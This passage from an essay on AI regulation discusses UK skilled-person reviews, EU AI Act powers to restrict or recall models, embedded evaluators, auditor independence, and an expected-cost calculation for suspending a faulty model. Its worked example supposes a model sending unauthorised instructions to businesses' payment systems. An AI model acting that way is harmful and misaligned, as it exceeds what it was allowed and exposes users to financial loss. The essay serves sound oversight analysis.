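British financial regulators can order a bank to hire a "skilled person", such as an accountant or a technical expert, to examine a problem and report to the regulator. They can also appoint the expert directly, and the bank pays in either case. They commission dozens of these reviews a year. Anyone who provides or used to provide services to the bank in the relevant area must give the expert reasonable help.

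Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom has a similar power, and the duty to help extends to people who used to work for the provider. An expert reviewing X's handling of Grok could therefore require help from X's former staff, at least those within reach of a British court.

Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many of the people who know how to test the most capable models have recently worked with the companies that make them. The rule doesn't automatically exclude such people, so the Commission will have to weigh experience against independence in each case.

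In the United States too, Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. An official can use a registry to find an auditor, but she will still need to know whether the auditor can get access to the model and the people who built it.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators, and they and other large AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, which now works inside the company, will publish its risk assessments. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its four embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

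Evaluators who are present during training can see things that nobody could find later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do this work, but the timing of the incident supports it. An evaluator who had seen the agents' notes in May would have been a witness for the regulator in July, and could have kept her own record, even if the whole OpenAI team had since left.

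### Whether auditors inherit the dependence

An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show her is in much the same position as the regulator that sent her. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results. But if the builders have left, the remaining staff may not know what an old claim meant, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found with "internal deployment". The auditor can't recover the builders' unrecorded reasoning by repeating their tests.

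She may also depend on the company for money. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or hold its shares. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would remove that conflict but might leave small organisations short of staff.

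The British arrangement handles payment better because, although the firm pays, the regulator can choose the expert, set the questions and receive the report. This doesn't guarantee a diligent review. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. The regulator should therefore ask for two lists covering everything the auditor could not check, one of what the company refused to provide and one of what nobody there could answer. The regulator could use the second list to judge how much knowledge was lost when the builders left.

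### Acting without an explanation

Regulators have stopped dangerous machines before anyone understood why they failed. After the second 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Investigators had barely begun their work, but two crashes of a new aircraft type within five months were reason enough to ground it. American regulators did not let the aircraft fly again until November 2020.

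Article 93 gives the Commission comparable powers over general-purpose models, and the implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies.

| What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|
| Require the provider to meet its documentation and representation duties | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Require the provider to reduce a risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level |
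| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market | The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and there appears at first sight to be an infringement |

None of these conditions requires anyone to know why the model misbehaves. Oddly, the wording requires an evaluation before the Commission orders a safeguard, but not before it withdraws the model. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably ask why a milder one wouldn't have worked. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent. It can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding instead of imposing its own measures.

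The Commission has not publicly used Article 93. A spokesman said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Could a company's failure to explain its model count as a reason to act? If the Commission needed a full account of why a neural network gave a particular answer, it could withdraw every chatbot on the market, because nobody can provide one. But a competent provider should be able to answer some more modest questions:

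- Which versions have the fault, and in what circumstances does it appear?
- Which safeguard should have stopped it, and why didn't it?
- What evidence shows that the proposed correction works?

The Act already requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their systemic risks. If a provider can't answer these questions by a reasonable deadline, the Commission could argue that the provider is not meeting that duty, which would help justify an interim measure. No court has ruled on this argument. The argument would be stronger if the Commission had already included the questions in its guidance, so that companies knew what records to keep.

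### A worked decision

Suppose a model used by many businesses has started sending unauthorised instructions to their payment systems. The people who trained the model have left, and the developer needs a month to investigate. The regulator estimates a 2% chance that the fault will cause a €500 million loss during that month. Suspending the model for the month would cost its users and the developer €6 million.

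The expected loss from leaving the model running is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

0.02 × €500 million = €10 million

The regulator should suspend the model if the expected loss from leaving it running is more than the €6 million cost of suspension. For a possible loss of €500 million, this means suspending the model if the chance of that loss is above 1.2% (6 ÷ 500). If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is €5 million and the regulator should leave the model running.

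The regulator may also have a milder option. Suppose blocking the model's connection to payment systems would cost €1 million and remove 70% of the risk.

| Choice | Expected cost if the chance is 2% | Expected cost if the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | €10 million | €5 million |
| Suspend it | €6 million | €6 million |
| Block the payment connection | €1 million + €3 million = €4 million | €1 million + €1.5 million = €2.5 million |

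Blocking the connection is now the best choice in both cases, but the regulator can rely on that only if somebody understands the fault well enough to know that most of the danger lies in payments. Otherwise the 70% is a guess, and the regulator may have to choose between suspending the whole model and leaving it alone. So a company that can't explain its model is likely to face broader restrictions than one that can, even if the fault is the same.

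The 2% is also a guess, and no tester could reliably distinguish it from 1%. The calculation is most useful for finding how high the regulator must think the chance is to justify acting. An official who thinks it is well above 1.2% should act, and one who thinks it is near 1.2% should spend a few days on more tests if she can do so safely.

In this calculation, a 2% chance of losing €500 million counts as no worse than a certain loss of €10 million. A regulator might reasonably pay more to avoid the €500 million risk, especially if the loss would bankrupt people who never chose to use the model. If the fault could kill someone, part of the harm has no obvious price.

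It also assumes that the investigation takes a month whatever the regulator does. But the developer has little reason to hurry while the model is earning money. Once the model is off, the developer loses money every day, so it may well assign engineers to the investigation and perhaps call the ones who left.

### What suspension can get wrong

Withdrawing a model can disrupt its users' work immediately. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. They found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people there began using tools to bypass such blocks.

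Most programmers can work without a chatbot for a few days, but a hospital that has built its records around one may not have enough staff to replace it. The regulator can give such users time to switch, or let them continue with a person checking each answer. It can also require them to have a fallback before they depend on a model. They need a fallback anyway in case the developer goes bankrupt.

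False alarms are harder to avoid. If the regulator suspends a model whenever the chance of a disaster is 2%, about 49 out of 50 suspensions will not prevent a disaster. With the figures above, 50 suspensions would cost €300 million and, on average, prevent one loss of €500 million. The policy would be worth its cost, but the regulator would appear to have been wrong 49 times and might lose political support long before it prevented a disaster.

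The regulator could make each suspension expire after, say, 30 days unless it renews the suspension with new evidence. It could also record its estimate of the chance of harm each time and later publish the estimates alongside the outcomes. If it kept estimating 10% and harm almost never occurred, everyone could see that it was overestimating the risk.

The most troubling objection is that a company losing money every day until it explains the system will produce an explanation, whether or not it is correct. The company may believe a wrong explanation, and if the builders have left, there may be nobody to contradict it. The threat of a fine for misleading information won't deter people who are honestly mistaken. A company might also stop looking for faults if it expected each one to lead to a suspension.

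The regulator can reduce this pressure by making the model's return depend on test results instead of an explanation. It should accept "we don't know why" from a company that reports a fault promptly and can show that the fault is contained. Larch's developer might never find out why the chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms, but it could still show an official its tests of the filter, let her try several hundred questions of her own, and keep the filter on while its engineers kept looking for the cause.
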